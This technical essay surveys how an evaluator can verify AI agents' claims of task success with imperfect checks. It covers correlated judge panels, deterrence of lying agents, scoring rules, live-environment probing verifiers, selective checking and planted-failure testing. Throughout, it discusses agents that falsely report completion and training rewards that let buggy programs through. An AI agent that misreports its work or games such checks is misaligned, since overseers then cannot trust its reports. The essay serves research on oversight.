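With *k* = 9 and an error correlation of φ = 0.391, the panel is equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation can't raise that number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong on 9.1% of the pairs, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

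Choosing models from different companies barely reduced the correlation, and the three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the correlation.

Some of the overlap in the judges' errors may come from the answer key. People disagreed about many of the pairs, and judges that agree with a large minority count as making the same error. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. Kohli tested classification and preference questions, so judges' errors may be correlated differently on long agent runs.

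A second check helps most when it uses different evidence from the first. Two models reading the same log will both miss a refund that the bank later returned. A query to the payments database and a call to the bank can fail for different reasons. Repeating the same check corrects only random errors. On MCP-Atlas, running the judge several times might settle the 72 unstable verdicts, but it would not fix the error when the judge rejects a correct paraphrase every time.

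### Deterrence with an unreliable check

Errors also weaken deterrence. A lying agent now pays the penalty only if the evaluator checks its claim and the check catches the failure, which happens with probability *qt*. Lying doesn't pay when

*q* ≥ *g* ÷ (*t*(*g* + *P*))

This is 1/*t* times the rate needed with a perfect check. With *g* = *P* = 1 and *t* = 0.8, the evaluator has to check 62.5% of claims instead of 50%. If *t* is below *g*/(*g* + *P*), even checking every claim isn't enough. This is always true for an evaluator that can only withhold the reward (*P* = 0), because a lying agent still gets 1 − *t*, or 0.2, on average when the evaluator checks everything. The evaluator therefore has to reward an admission of failure by at least that much.

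When checks make mistakes, some honest agents are penalized. In 100 tasks with 70 true claims, the evaluator runs about 44 checks, and about 4 of them fail an agent that did its work. If the policy deters all lies, every failed check is a false alarm. The evaluator knows this but still has to impose the penalty, which makes commitment even harder.

At the lowest checking rate that deters lying, a successful agent gains *g*(*s* + *t* − 1)/*t* on average by claiming success, which is 0.875 here instead of the 1 it would gain without false alarms. Raising the penalty doesn't change this average. With *P* = 9, the evaluator checks only 12.5% of claims and penalises 1.25% of honest ones instead of 6.25%, but each false alarm lowers the agent's payoff by 10 instead of 2. Because false alarms reduce the average gain from success, they also reduce the agent's gain from effort.

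The same index appears in training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, shows that errors multiply the training signal by *s* + *t* − 1 if they depend only on whether the answer is correct. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training and finds that the agent improves if the index is positive, drifts if it is zero, and gets worse if it is negative. Training can therefore tolerate a much weaker check than a decision about one refund can, since random errors average out over many runs.

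*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tests how wrong verdicts affect a model's performance on programming tasks. The model's best average test score was 0.892 when the verifier misjudged 5% of right programs and 5% of wrong ones, 0.869 when both rates were 30%, and 0.781 when both were 50%. Verdicts that are wrong half the time are no better than coin flips, so most of the 0.781 presumably reflects what the model could already do. Nearly all of the settings were run only once.

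A check can also work well on average but fail on particular tasks. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined training with test suites that accept some wrong programs. Wrong answers did not become more common overall, which is what the theory predicts when the index is positive. Yet close to half of the reward that the weak tests let through went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks that code analysis could have identified in advance.

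### Grades that make honesty the best report

The cutoff rule for home exams gives 0 to any student whose retake doesn't match the reported score. This fails when the retake is noisy, because a student who honestly reports an average of 0.8 may get 0.7 on the retake and receive 0. Meir and colleagues therefore require only that honest students receive at least their true score on average, instead of every time. They assume that the retake is also right on average.

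Their solution uses a *proper scoring rule*, a formula that scores a forecast against the outcome and gives the highest average score to an honest forecast. One such rule gives a forecast *x* and an outcome *y* the score 2*xy* − *x*². If *y* averages 0.8, the average score is 1.6*x* − *x*², which is highest at *x* = 0.8.

The teacher can't simply apply this formula to the students who retake the exam and give the others their reported score plus a constant. Meir and colleagues prove that this is truthful only if the teacher checks everyone. Their linear mechanism instead makes the whole procedure, including the random choice of whom to check, work as a scoring rule:

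1. The teacher checks a student who reports *x* with probability *x*.
2. A student whom the teacher doesn't check receives *x* + 1/4.
3. A student who scores *y* on the retake receives 2*y* − 3/4, whatever they reported.

For a student whose true average is *v*, the expected grade is

*x*(2*v* − 3/4) + (1 − *x*)(*x* + 1/4) = 1/4 + 2*vx* − *x*²

This is the scoring rule plus a constant, so the best report is *x* = *v*. A higher report raises the grade given when there is no check, but it also makes a check more likely.

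| True average | Chance of a check if honest | Average grade if honest | Average grade after reporting 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 100% | 1.25 | 1.25 |

An honest student whose true average is *v* receives (*v* − 1/2)² more than *v*. If true averages are spread evenly from 0 to 1, this bias averages 1/12 and the teacher checks half of the students. With perfect checks, the cutoff rule could achieve the same average bias by checking about 23% of them, and it would never give a grade below 0. Under the rule used here, an honest student who has a very bad day can receive −0.75.

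A more general version reduces the bias and the number of checks but needs harsher grades. With one setting, the teacher checks a third of these students and the average bias falls to about 0.05, but the lowest possible grade is −3.85. Meir and colleagues conjecture that, under limited liability, no valid rule does better than choosing at random between checking everyone and giving everyone full marks.

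They also describe a rule that needs no checks in equilibrium if the teacher knows exactly how many students have each true score. The teacher checks only when too many students report the same score. An evaluator almost never has such exact information about its agents.

An evaluator could use the linear mechanism by asking an agent for the probability that it succeeded, with *y* = 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. But if *s* = 0.9 and *t* = 0.8, the check isn't right on average, because a success passes only 90% of the time and a failure passes 20% of the time. The agent's best report is then its probability of passing, which is 0.2 + 0.7 × its probability of success. To convert this back to the probability of success, the evaluator would have to estimate *s* and *t*.

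### Choosing a test to fit the claim

When several checks are available, the evaluator can choose one after hearing the claim. Ball and Kattwinkel (2025), in *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*, study this choice for pass-or-fail tests. The agent has a private type, such as "did the work" or "didn't", and each type has its own probability of passing each test. Any agent can also fail on purpose, and the evaluator can't tell whether it did.

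Because an agent can fail a test on purpose, the principal can safely reward a pass but not a fail. If a test separates capable agents from incapable ones, the principal can reserve a benefit for the capable agents but not for the incapable ones, since capable agents would fail the test to get it.

Ball and Kattwinkel call a test more *discerning* for a type if that type does relatively better on it than every other type. Suppose one test passes 90% of successes and 20% of failures, while a stricter one passes 60% and 15%. The stricter test catches more failures, but the first is more discerning for success. An evaluator could randomly fail a third of the runs that pass the first test, and would then pass 60% of successes and only 13% of failures. The first test can therefore achieve anything the stricter one can.

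If each type has a most discerning test, the principal can always use the test that matches the agent's claim. An evaluator would look for a reservation after a claimed booking and for a payment after a claimed refund. Sometimes no such test exists, as with the strict and lenient checks in the earlier table, because neither can reproduce the other's results.

In the paper's main application, honest agents always pass the matching test, so *s* is 1. Ball and Kattwinkel note that arbitrarily severe punishments would then make an unreliable test almost as good as a perfect one. They exclude such punishments by letting the agent walk away. When *s* is below 1, honest agents sometimes fail the test, so severe punishments fall on them too.

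### When the agent is honestly wrong

A check can fail because the agent lied, because the agent was honestly mistaken about its success, or because the check itself was wrong. Suppose that 100 claims include 85 true ones, 10 honest mistakes and 5 lies. With *s* = 0.9 and *t* = 0.8, about 20.5 checks fail on average, of which 8.5 are false alarms, 8 are honest mistakes and 4 are lies. If the evaluator penalized every failed check, about four in five penalties would therefore fall on agents that had not lied.

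Deterrence can't remove honest mistakes, because the agent doesn't know which of its claims are false. Suppose an agent believes it completed 76 tasks but completed only 70 of them. Even if it never lies, *p* is 0.92. Checking half of the 76 claims with a perfect check may deter lies, but it leaves three mistakes undetected on average and loses 490. Checking all of them loses 380. With the imperfect check, 0.92 lies just above the interval, so the evaluator should accept these claims without checking them unless it also needs the checks for deterrence.

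A harsher penalty would make the agent more cautious without giving it more information about whether it had succeeded. The agent would stop claiming success when it was unsure, so the evaluator would see fewer false claims but would also miss some completed work.

In Khalfan's *Optimal Allocation with Noisy Inspection* (2023), a principal decides whether to accept an agent's project, such as a grant proposal. The agent wants the project accepted whatever its value, and has only a noisy signal of that value. Inspection is costly but always reveals the true value, so the errors in this model come from the agent's signal, not from the check.

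When it is worth treating reports differently at all, the best policy divides them into high and low. The principal inspects every project with a high report and accepts it only if its value exceeds a threshold. It never inspects projects with low reports, but accepts them with a small probability so that their agents have no reason to exaggerate. Accepting some of these projects resembles rewarding an agent for admitting failure. Checking only a random share of the high reports isn't enough because an inspection here also reveals something the agent didn't know, whereas in models where agents know the truth, it only confirms an honest report.

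The policy is still less efficient than one that could use the agent's signal directly. The principal accepts some poor projects without inspecting them, and inspects others that could have been decided from the signal alone. The principal also rejects inspected projects that are only slightly worth accepting, because a stricter standard gives agents with weak signals less reason to exaggerate.

An agent can often reduce its own errors by looking at the result before it reports. If it is still unsure, a reward based on a proper scoring rule gives it a reason to say so, and the evaluator can then check the claims that fall inside the interval.

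## What changes when checking means acting in the environment?

A database query reads a record without changing it. But often nobody has written the query, or the application has no way to run one, so the evaluator has to open the program and look around as a user would. Checking this way introduces five complications that the rules so far don't cover.

Some evidence can appear only when an evaluator looks for it. *VeriCUA: Learning Proactive Verification for Reliable GUI Agent Rewards* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to disable the Presenter Console in a presentation program. No screenshot of the run showed the setting, but a probe could find it in the options menu.

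A probe can change the state it is meant to check. *VeriCUA: Verification as Agentic Exploration for Computer-Using Agents* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reads a phone's clipboard only after all other probes, because reading it disturbs the screen. A careless probe could make a false claim true, for example by saving a document that the agent had left unsaved.

The environment's state can also change without anyone probing it. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) includes a clinic-booking task in which a session's location changes after the agent has seen it. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 0 of 16 tasks when nothing on the review page mentioned the location, in 2 of 16 when the page linked to the source, and in 15 of 16 when it showed the new location. *EnvOS* scores each run by the state at the moment the agent commits to the booking. An evaluator that checked an hour later might find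 that the location had changed again and fail a correct booking.

Rerunning the agent does not reliably recover a lost state. The same actions may lead to a different state, and two states with identical screenshots can have different unsaved edits. The scoring can also vary. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) dropped one task because its official scoring program gave opposite verdicts on the same solution.

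Finally, the evaluator finds out how many steps a check will take only as it carries out the check. In the Presenter Console task, a probe that had information about which menu to open needed two steps, while one that had only a description of what to look for took nine and never found the setting.

### Deciding again after every probe

With several probes available, the evaluator faces a sequence of decisions. After each result it can accept, reject, probe again or *abstain*, which means leaving the claim undecided. An abstention might send the claim to a person or keep the run out of the training data. If *V*(*p*) is the lowest expected loss from this point on, then

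*V*(*p*) = min[(1 − *p*)*A*, *pR*, *H*, *c* + average of *V*(*p′*)]

where *H* is the loss from abstaining and *p′* is the success probability after the next probe's result. The last term includes what later probes could add.

The classic version has a single kind of probe that the evaluator can repeat. Abraham Wald solved it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), one of the works on which Wang and colleagues based AMV-Guard, their system for checking an agent's memories before it acts. After every observation, Wald's test calculates

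P(results so far | success) ÷ P(results so far | failure)

It accepts when this ratio reaches an upper threshold, rejects when the ratio falls to a lower one, and otherwise continues. To keep both error rates near 5%, the thresholds are 0.95/0.05 = 19 and 1/19. E-valuator tracks the inverse of this ratio and has only one threshold, for flagging failures.

If a probe passes 90% of successes and catches 80% of failures, a pass multiplies the ratio by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 and a fail divides it by 8. After two passes the ratio is about 20, and the evaluator accepts. After two fails it is 1/64, and the evaluator rejects. After one of each it is 0.56, and the evaluator probes again. Two probes are enough to reach a decision on 82% of successes and 68% of failures. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

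That result holds only if the observations are independent and equally accurate, take the same effort, and don't change the thing observed. Probes in a live environment can violate all these conditions. A call to a bank takes more effort than a glance at a page, and if the page is wrong, two screenshots of it will mislead the evaluator in the same way.

### Planning over beliefs

The evaluator has to choose among probes, and their order matters when they change the state. Suppose an agent claims to have corrected a report and saved it. Reading the file on disk and looking at the open window are both harmless. But closing the window to reopen the file may discard unsaved corrections, and then no probe can show whether the agent made them.

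The evaluator needs a *belief* instead of a single *p*. A belief gives a probability for each state the environment might be in: corrected and saved, corrected but unsaved, or not corrected. For each probe, the evaluator also needs to know what result every state would produce and what state the probe would leave behind. It can then find the best plan by working backwards from the last possible probe. Computer scientists call this problem a partially observable Markov decision process. Solving it exactly quickly becomes impractical, since even three probes chosen from ten can run in 720 sequences, each with eight possible sets of results.

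AMV-Guard handles a simpler case, where checks differ in cost and reliability but don't change the environment. In one of its test conditions, one check costs 1 and is right 70% of the time, and another costs 3 and is always right. Suppose both are available for the parcel whose stored address has a 72% chance of being correct. Let a wrong delivery cost 100 and declining to ship cost 20, whether or not the address was right.

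| Plan | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Ship without checking | 28 |
| Decline | 20 |
| Run the cheap check and ship if it confirms the address | 17.6 |
| Run the reliable check and ship if it confirms the address | 8.6 |
| Run the cheap check, then the reliable one | 9.6 |

The easier check helps if it is the only one available. If the reliable check is also available, running the easier one is wasted effort, because the agent should run the reliable check whatever the easier one finds.

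Higher stakes can also make a check useless. If only the cheap check is available, the agent should ship without checking when a wrong delivery costs less than about 47, check when it costs between 47 and 128, and decline without checking when it costs more. Above 140, shipping would be a mistake even if the check confirmed the address. Wang and colleagues prove that every imperfect check has such an upper limit.

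AMV-Guard approximates the full plan by looking one check ahead, or two if no single check seems worthwhile. Without the second step, it let through only 17% of the safe actions in its development tasks. Turning that step on raised the share to 100% and the average cost of checks from 0.06 to 1.21. In a separate set of 2,000 constructed cases, an exact planner ran more than one check 38% of the time, compared with 7% for a one-step rule, yet its checks cost less on average (2.5 compared with 4.0).

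### A verifier that learns when to stop

The exact planner knows how reliable each check is. An evaluator exploring an unfamiliar program doesn't, and has to learn from experience which probes tend to be useful. The VeriCUA of Wang, Lu and colleagues does this with two models, a judge that it trains and a probe model that stays fixed:

1. The judge reads the task, the agent's actions and its latest screenshots. It writes three to five conditions for success and marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved.
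2. If every condition is satisfied, it declares success. If any is violated, it declares failure.
3. Otherwise, the probe model operates the live program for up to 15 steps to investigate the unresolved conditions, and returns what it found with screenshots.
4. The judge updates its marks and decides again. It can call the probe model twice at most.

Training this judge is harder than training an agent. An agent can attempt a task several times from the same starting point, and the training algorithm can compare the attempts. The judge starts from the state the agent left behind, which a rerun may not reproduce and the first probe may alter. It therefore gets one attempt per state, and the algorithm compares its reward with rewards from other tasks in the same batch. The benchmark's scoring program determines the true outcome before any probe can disturb the state.

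With only one attempt, nobody can see whether the judge would have been right without probing. The reward has to teach it when to stop:

| Final verdict | Without probing | After probing |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unresolved | −1.0 | −1.0 |

If a verdict from the screenshots alone is correct with probability *a*, stopping immediately earns 1.7*a* − 0.7 on average. A probe that always led to the right verdict would earn 0.7. Probing is therefore worthwhile only when *a* is below about 0.82, which means that *p*, the probability that the agent succeeded, is between about 0.18 and 0.82.

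In the running case, the evaluator should check a claim when *p* is between 0.25 and 0.95, because a false accept is five times as bad as a false reject. This reward penalizes the two errors equally, so at *p* = 0.9 it trains the judge to accept a claim that the evaluator should check. It also penalizes an unresolved verdict more than a wrong one, so the judge learns to guess rather than abstain. A developer with different losses would need to change the reward values before training.

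Wang, Lu and colleagues tested the judge on desktop, mobile and web tasks and measured how often its verdicts agreed with the scoring programs. Judges given instructions but not this training agreed 68–70% of the time on average, whether they used a 4-billion-parameter model or GPT-5.4. The trained 4-billion-parameter judge agreed 74.08% of the time and used 47.6–59.8% fewer probe tokens than GPT-5.4 with worked examples. This count excludes the tokens the judges themselves used.

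Most of the trained judge's average advantage over GPT-5.4 without examples came from mobile tasks, where it scored 77.5% agreement against 64.0%. On desktop tasks, the only kind it was trained on, the two were nearly equal, at 82.0% and 81.9%. The test kept only runs that ended the same way in six repetitions, so it provides little evidence about states that are hard to reproduce.

Much of the saving came from the trained judge giving the probe model better instructions. In 33 desktop cases where the screenshots omitted the decisive evidence, 48% of the probe's actions targeted relevant evidence when GPT-5.4 instructed it, compared with 62% when the trained judge did. Aimless scrolling and waiting fell from 16% to 6%.

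After training with the trained judge's verdicts as rewards, the agent solved 47.1% of 280 tasks within four tries, up from 43.9% before training. On the 74 tasks that involved several applications, none of which it had trained on, the share rose from 17.6% to 23.0%. With rewards from the untrained judge, the agent solved 45.7% of all tasks, about four fewer than with the trained judge. That difference is encouraging but could easily be chance.

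### A verifier that can abstain

VeriCUA, by Sun and colleagues, relies on a wider choice of evidence and strict rules about what counts, rather than a trained policy for probing. It can read the recorded run, look at the current screen, and query files, databases and stored settings. Before writing its conditions for success, it explores the application to find where this data is kept, since a condition that names the wrong folder would fail every run.

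Its rules separate *attested* evidence, such as a file read or a screenshot taken after an action, from *asserted* evidence, such as the agent's final message. The verifier can use asserted evidence to decide where to look, but not to establish that a condition holds. When it has access to the machine, it can confirm a condition from one attested reading of stored data, but it needs two separate findings against a condition to refute it. The verifier accepts if it has confirmed every mandatory condition, rejects if it has refuted any, and otherwise abstains.

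In one Android task, the agent was asked to record one video and reported that it had done so, but the phone's media store contained three new clips. Two simpler methods accepted the run, and this verifier rejected it.

| Environment | Judge that sees the final screenshot | Script written for the task | VeriCUA | Share of runs VeriCUA decided | Its accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 78.4% | 82.4% | 90.5% | 82% | 95.1% |
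| OSWorld (desktop) | 73.4% | 75.9% | 79.5% | 78% | 88.7% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 71.6% | 76.9% | 86.4% | 70% | 91.6% |

Across the three environments, VeriCUA rejected about 80% of the agents' false reports of completion. The overall accuracies count each abstention as a rejection, so a verifier can score well by abstaining often when most runs fail. On ScienceBoard, agents succeeded in only 23.7% of runs, so a rule that rejected everything would have scored 76%. The accuracy on decided runs is more informative, but it leaves out the 18–30% of runs on which VeriCUA abstained. Dropping those runs from a training set may do little harm, but someone has to resolve them when a customer is waiting for a refund.

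On OSWorld, 80% of the runs that VeriCUA accepted were successes according to the official scoring. In the running case, an evaluator that can still run a perfect check should accept a claim without it only if the claim is more than 95% likely to be true. Sun and colleagues attribute about 18 of the 28 apparent false accepts to errors in the official scoring, but correcting those errors raises the 80% to about 93%, which is slightly below the 95% threshold.

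Reading stored data made the largest difference. When VeriCUA could use only the phone's screen, it decided 45% of AndroidWorld runs and recognised 58% of the successes. When it could also read files and databases, it decided 82% of the runs and recognised 88% of the successes. It wrongly accepted 3 of the 41 failures in both cases.

This access also made probing safer. The verifier can run only a fixed list of read commands, and it compares the stored data it reads before and after to detect any change. On AndroidWorld, Sun and colleagues save the phone's final state as a snapshot, which they can restore in about 15 seconds and probe again. The single-attempt constraint therefore depends partly on who controls the machine, since an evaluator can take a snapshot of its own emulator but not of a bank's systems.

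### What running things adds

Both versions of VeriCUA issue verdicts, whereas Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify by Doing*, used probes to improve the agent's work. An agent made six attempts at a task over three rounds, while an evaluator inspected the results with tools, picked the best one and suggested changes to how the agent and the evaluator worked. Neither saw the official score. To measure what the inspections contributed, they repeated the experiment with an evaluator that could only read the existing traces.

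| Tasks | With live inspection | Traces only |
|---|---|---|
| Business workflows (share passed) | 37.0% | 34.3% |
| Banking conversations (share passed) | 49.5% | 46.0% |
| Professional documents (average quality score) | 82.4% | 80.5% |

The gains are small relative to the variation between runs (standard deviations of 1.4–2.2 points), but they are all in the same direction. Sometimes a probe also showed the agent what to do. In a marketing task, the agent's attempts had missed a contact sheet. The evaluator retrieved it, and the method it used became an instruction for the agent's next attempt, which succeeded. But an evaluator can also misread the right record. In a finance task, it mistook a file's timestamp for a business date and chose a failing result.

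An evaluator could also have a model write a checking program. Yin and colleagues tested this on 222 tasks, running each program on correct solutions, including unusual ones, and on incorrect ones. When success depended on the state of the environment, programs from 19 models accepted only 27.7% of correct solutions on average. A check with that acceptance rate would have an index *s* + *t* − 1 of 0.277 even if it caught every failure, just below the 0.3 needed to justify a check in the running case.

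One retail task shows how live execution can help. A customer wanted to exchange an item, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a checking program in each of two software set-ups. In one, it first carried out the exchange in a test environment and recorded the resulting state, and its program accepted all 9 correct solutions. In the other, it wrote down the exchange it expected without completing it, and its program rejected all 9. Both programs rejected all 8 incorrect solutions, so testing them only on incorrect solutions would not have revealed the difference.

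Models can also use up their allowed code executions before they have written a check. Each model could execute code in the environment 20 times while writing its checking program. In one software set-up, GPT-6-astra on a high reasoning setting used all 20 before writing a first version in 30 of 32 customer-service tasks, compared with none on a low setting. In another set-up, this happened in 20 tasks on the high setting and 7 on the low one. The high setting also lowered the overall score on tasks that depend on the environment's state. Yin and colleagues recommend saving some executions for testing the finished program, and treating a test that could not run as unresolved instead of failed.

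### When the trace is the better source

Sometimes the only conclusive probe is risky. To prove that a cancelled card no longer works, an evaluator might have to try to pay with it. The evaluator should subtract the expected damage from the benefit of the check. For a refund claim with *p* = 0.5, a perfect check reduces the expected loss by 5 in the running case. If the probe has a 1 in 200 chance of causing a loss of 1,000, the expected damage is also 5, and the evaluator gains nothing by probing. Lin and colleagues list irreversible actions and environments that nobody can reset as limitations of their method.

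Probing can also add work without improving accuracy. In tests by Wang, Lu and colleagues, an earlier probing system called VAGEN agreed with the scoring programs 64.0% of the time. ZeroGUI, which only reads screenshots, reached 65.2% with the same underlying model, although it used a majority vote over four tries.

Searching a recording more thoroughly also has limited value. On 1,019 recorded runs, Sun and colleagues' verifier reached 87.2% accuracy, while the same model reached 87.0% with a single reading of the last few screenshots. The search used about ten times as many tokens as three simpler judges combined. It helped more on the 284 hardest runs, raising accuracy from 57.0% to 70.4%, but Claude Opus 4.8 reached 69.7% on those runs with a single reading. A stronger model can therefore substitute for a longer search of the same recording, but if the recording would look the same whether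 or not the agent had succeeded, the evaluator needs access to the environment.

A claim of success is correct only if every condition holds, so an evaluator can reject it after finding one violation. In one recorded run, an agent had to find the closest park and gave a plausible answer, but a map 18 steps before the end showed a closer park. Two of three judges missed this. An evaluator that notices the map has no need to probe the environment. Some bad signs in a trace are less conclusive, because an agent may correct an early mistake and a payment that times out may still go through.

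The same asymmetry helps the evaluator decide what to probe first. Wang, Lu and colleagues describe an agent that had to add notes to every slide of a presentation. GPT-5.4 requested a comparison of all the slides and never reached a verdict. The trained judge prompted the probe model to find one slide without notes, and stopped once the probe model found one.

If conditions are independent and the evaluator can stop at the first violation, it should start with the condition that has the highest chance of failing per unit of effort needed to check it. Suppose a query takes 1 unit of effort and has a 10% chance of showing that a payment is missing, while a call to Finance takes 10 units and has a 40% chance of showing that nobody approved it. Starting with the query takes 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 units on average, and starting with the call takes 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 10.6. The query should come first,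 even though the call is four times as likely to expose a false claim.

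## How can an evaluator learn how accurate its checks are?

So far the evaluator has known *s* and *t*, but its own record of checks doesn't contain them. Suppose it checks a random sample of claims and 74% pass. Some of those passes are real successes and some are failures that the check missed. If θ is the share of claims that are true,

pass rate = θ*s* + (1 − θ)(1 − *t*)

Solving for θ gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, named after the two researchers who published it in 1978:

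θ = (pass rate + *t* − 1) ÷ (*s* + *t* − 1)

Lee and colleagues apply this formula to language models that grade answers. With *s* = 0.9 and *t* = 0.8, the true success rate is 0.54/0.7, or 77%. If *t* is 0.7, the rate is 0.44/0.6, or 73%. Running the same check on another thousand claims would measure the pass rate more precisely, but it wouldn't show which value of *t* is right.

### Two kinds of ignorance

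Several economic models let the evaluator start with little knowledge of the agents, including how often they succeed. Most of these models still assume that a check reveals the truth, so they don't address uncertainty about how accurate the checks are.

In Ben-Porath and colleagues' model of agents competing for one prize, the principal knows how likely each value is. *Distributionally Robust Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Bayrak, Koçyiğit and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the principal knows much less, such as only the lowest and highest possible value for each agent. It seeks the rule with the best expected payoff under the least favourable distribution, and again finds that the principal should name a favoured agent. Suppose one patch is worth between 0.4 and 0.7 and another between 0.2 and 1. The company favours the first because its lowest possible value is higher. It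 merges that patch without checking it unless the other agent's reported value, minus the cost of a check, is above 0.4. However, this model still assumes that an inspection reveals a patch's value perfectly, at a known cost.

Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet (2025), in *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors*, don't assume that even the range is known. In each of *T* rounds, a planner gives a resource to one of several agents without knowing how much each tends to value it. The planner can audit the winner afterwards but can't take the resource back, so it punishes liars by excluding them from later rounds. It has to learn how often each agent would win if everyone were honest, because that determines how much an agent would lose by being excluded. The number of audits grows only with the logarithm of *T*, and the total loss from giving the resource to the wrong agent doesn't grow with *T*.

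Dai and colleagues' main model assumes exact audits, but an extension allows errors of a size unknown to the planner. If agents can distort an audit by a limited amount, the guarantee still holds, because they all exaggerate equally and their ranking stays the same. Random errors do more damage. If an audit is wrong with probability ε, the loss can grow in proportion to ε*T* log *T*, so Dai and colleagues suggest that ε should be at most 1/√*T*, which is 1% over 10,000 rounds. A check that misses 20% of failures far exceeds that limit. The mechanism tolerates small errors but doesn't measure them. Das and colleagues' learning algorithm handles a mix of agents that changes every round, but it assumes that audits always detect a false report.

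### Claims that nobody checks

An evaluator learning from experience sees outcomes only for the claims it checked. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) describes the same problem in lending, bail and hiring. A bank finds out whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. The evaluator's problem is worse than the bank's, because neither accepting nor rejecting a claim reveals whether it was true.

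In the refund example, the evaluator checks claims that lack a confirmation and accepts the rest without checking. About 3% of the accepted claims are false. Suppose that share rises to 27%, perhaps because a bank has started to return refunds. The confirmed claims now have a *p* of 0.73 and need checks, but the evaluator's record looks the same as before because it includes no checks of those claims.

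Statisticians can correct for selective checking if the choice of cases depends only on recorded information and every kind of case has some chance of selection. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), for example, requires both. If staff choose claims on an unrecorded hunch, the data may narrow the answer only to a range. An evaluator can meet both conditions by drawing its checks at random with known probabilities.

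Insurers often investigate only the claims that look most fraudulent. In simulations by Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, an insurer that did this could fail to learn what fraud looks like, however many claims it investigated. An insurer that chose claims at random, with probability proportional to their predicted chance of fraud, appeared to learn correctly. An evaluator using the random method would check refund claims with a 50% chance of being false about 18 times as often as those with a 2.7% chance, but it would check some of both.

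### Tasting apples

Learning theorists call this problem *apple tasting*, after *Apple tasting* (2000). *Apple Tasting Revisited* (Grant and Leslie, 2021) describes a packing plant that has to recognise rotten apples by their appearance. Tasting an apple shows whether it is rotten, but the plant can't sell it afterwards. If the plant tastes only apples that look bad, it never learns about rot that doesn't show.

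An evaluator can learn how accurate its checks are by also verifying a random sample of claims that look true, and a few are often enough. If 27% of confirmed refund claims are false, ten random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one failure, compared with 24% at the old rate of about 3%. At the old rate, those ten checks cost 50 and prevent an expected loss of 27, so the evaluator pays a net 23 for the information. This is a good reason to keep a minimum rate of random checks, even on trusted claims.

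*Deterministic Apple Tasting* proves that a learner doesn't need randomness if one of the rules it is considering classifies every item correctly. But no rule based on traces can classify every claim correctly if a success and a failure can leave the same trace. An agent could also exploit a predictable schedule for verifying claims.

Apple tasting belongs to a wider theory called *partial monitoring*, which covers repeated decisions whose losses the decision-maker doesn't always see. It measures performance by *regret*, the extra loss compared with always taking whichever single action turns out best. Antos, Bartók and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games*, sort problems with two possible outcomes by how fast regret must grow over *T* rounds, leaving out certain borderline cases:

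| Class | Growth of regret | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | None | One action is always best |
| Easy | About √*T* | Useful actions reveal enough to learn from |
| Hard | *T*^(2/3) | Learning requires an action that is otherwise never worth taking |
| Hopeless | *T* | No action reveals what the learner needs to know |

Apple tasting is easy in this sense. Choosing between accepting, rejecting and running a perfect check is also easy if *c* is below *AR*/(*A* + *R*), or 16.7 in the running case, because an evaluator unsure whether to accept or reject would check anyway and learn from the result. Above 16.7 the problem becomes hard. The earlier rule against ever checking when *c* is this high assumed that the evaluator knew *p*. An evaluator that doesn't know *p* has to run some checks just to learn whether to accept or reject. Over a million claims, √*T* is 1,000 and *T*^(2/3)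 is 10,000, so learning adds much more loss in the hard case, though still little per claim.

An evaluator that doesn't know how accurate its check is may be unable to work out whether to use it, no matter how many claims it checks. Suppose that 74% of claims pass and *s* is 0.9. If 80% of claims are true and *t* is 0.9, the evaluator should check them. If 68% are true and *t* is 0.6, it should reject them all. Both cases produce the same pass rate, so the evaluator needs evidence from outside its ordinary checks to tell them apart.

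### Planted failures

An evaluator can measure a check's accuracy most directly by deliberately creating failures and running the check on them. For example, it can issue refunds in a test copy of the payments system, cancel some of them, and count how many of the cancelled refunds the check marks as failed. OverclaimBench similarly planted defects to test agents' reviews.

Suppose the check catches 59 planted failures out of 59. If its real catch rate were 95%, the chance of this would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.9%, and for a worse check it would be lower still. The result therefore supports a catch rate of at least 95%, at 95% confidence. Fewer planted failures are enough for a weaker guarantee:

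| Catch rate to establish | Planted failures if the check catches all | If it misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

The evaluator also needs known successes to measure *s*, because a check can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. In *EnterpriseSynth* (2026), a project that generates training data for agents, the verifier accepted all 45 correct runs but caught only 57–80% of planted errors in a first test, a weakness that testing only on correct runs would not have revealed. After repairs it caught 98%, though this figure may be too high if the same kinds of error guided the repairs. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) avoids that problem by using planted violations to develop its scanners but not in the final evaluation.

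The 95% guarantee applies only to failures like the planted ones. *DataTrace* (2026) compares faults planted in data pipelines with faults from ten real incidents. The real faults were almost all logic errors that produced no error message, while the planted ones included structural faults, many with obvious symptoms. The two sets had no fault types in common, but models that did better on planted faults also did better on real ones. An evaluator may therefore be able to use planted failures to tell which of two checks is better, but not to estimate how many real failures either would catch.

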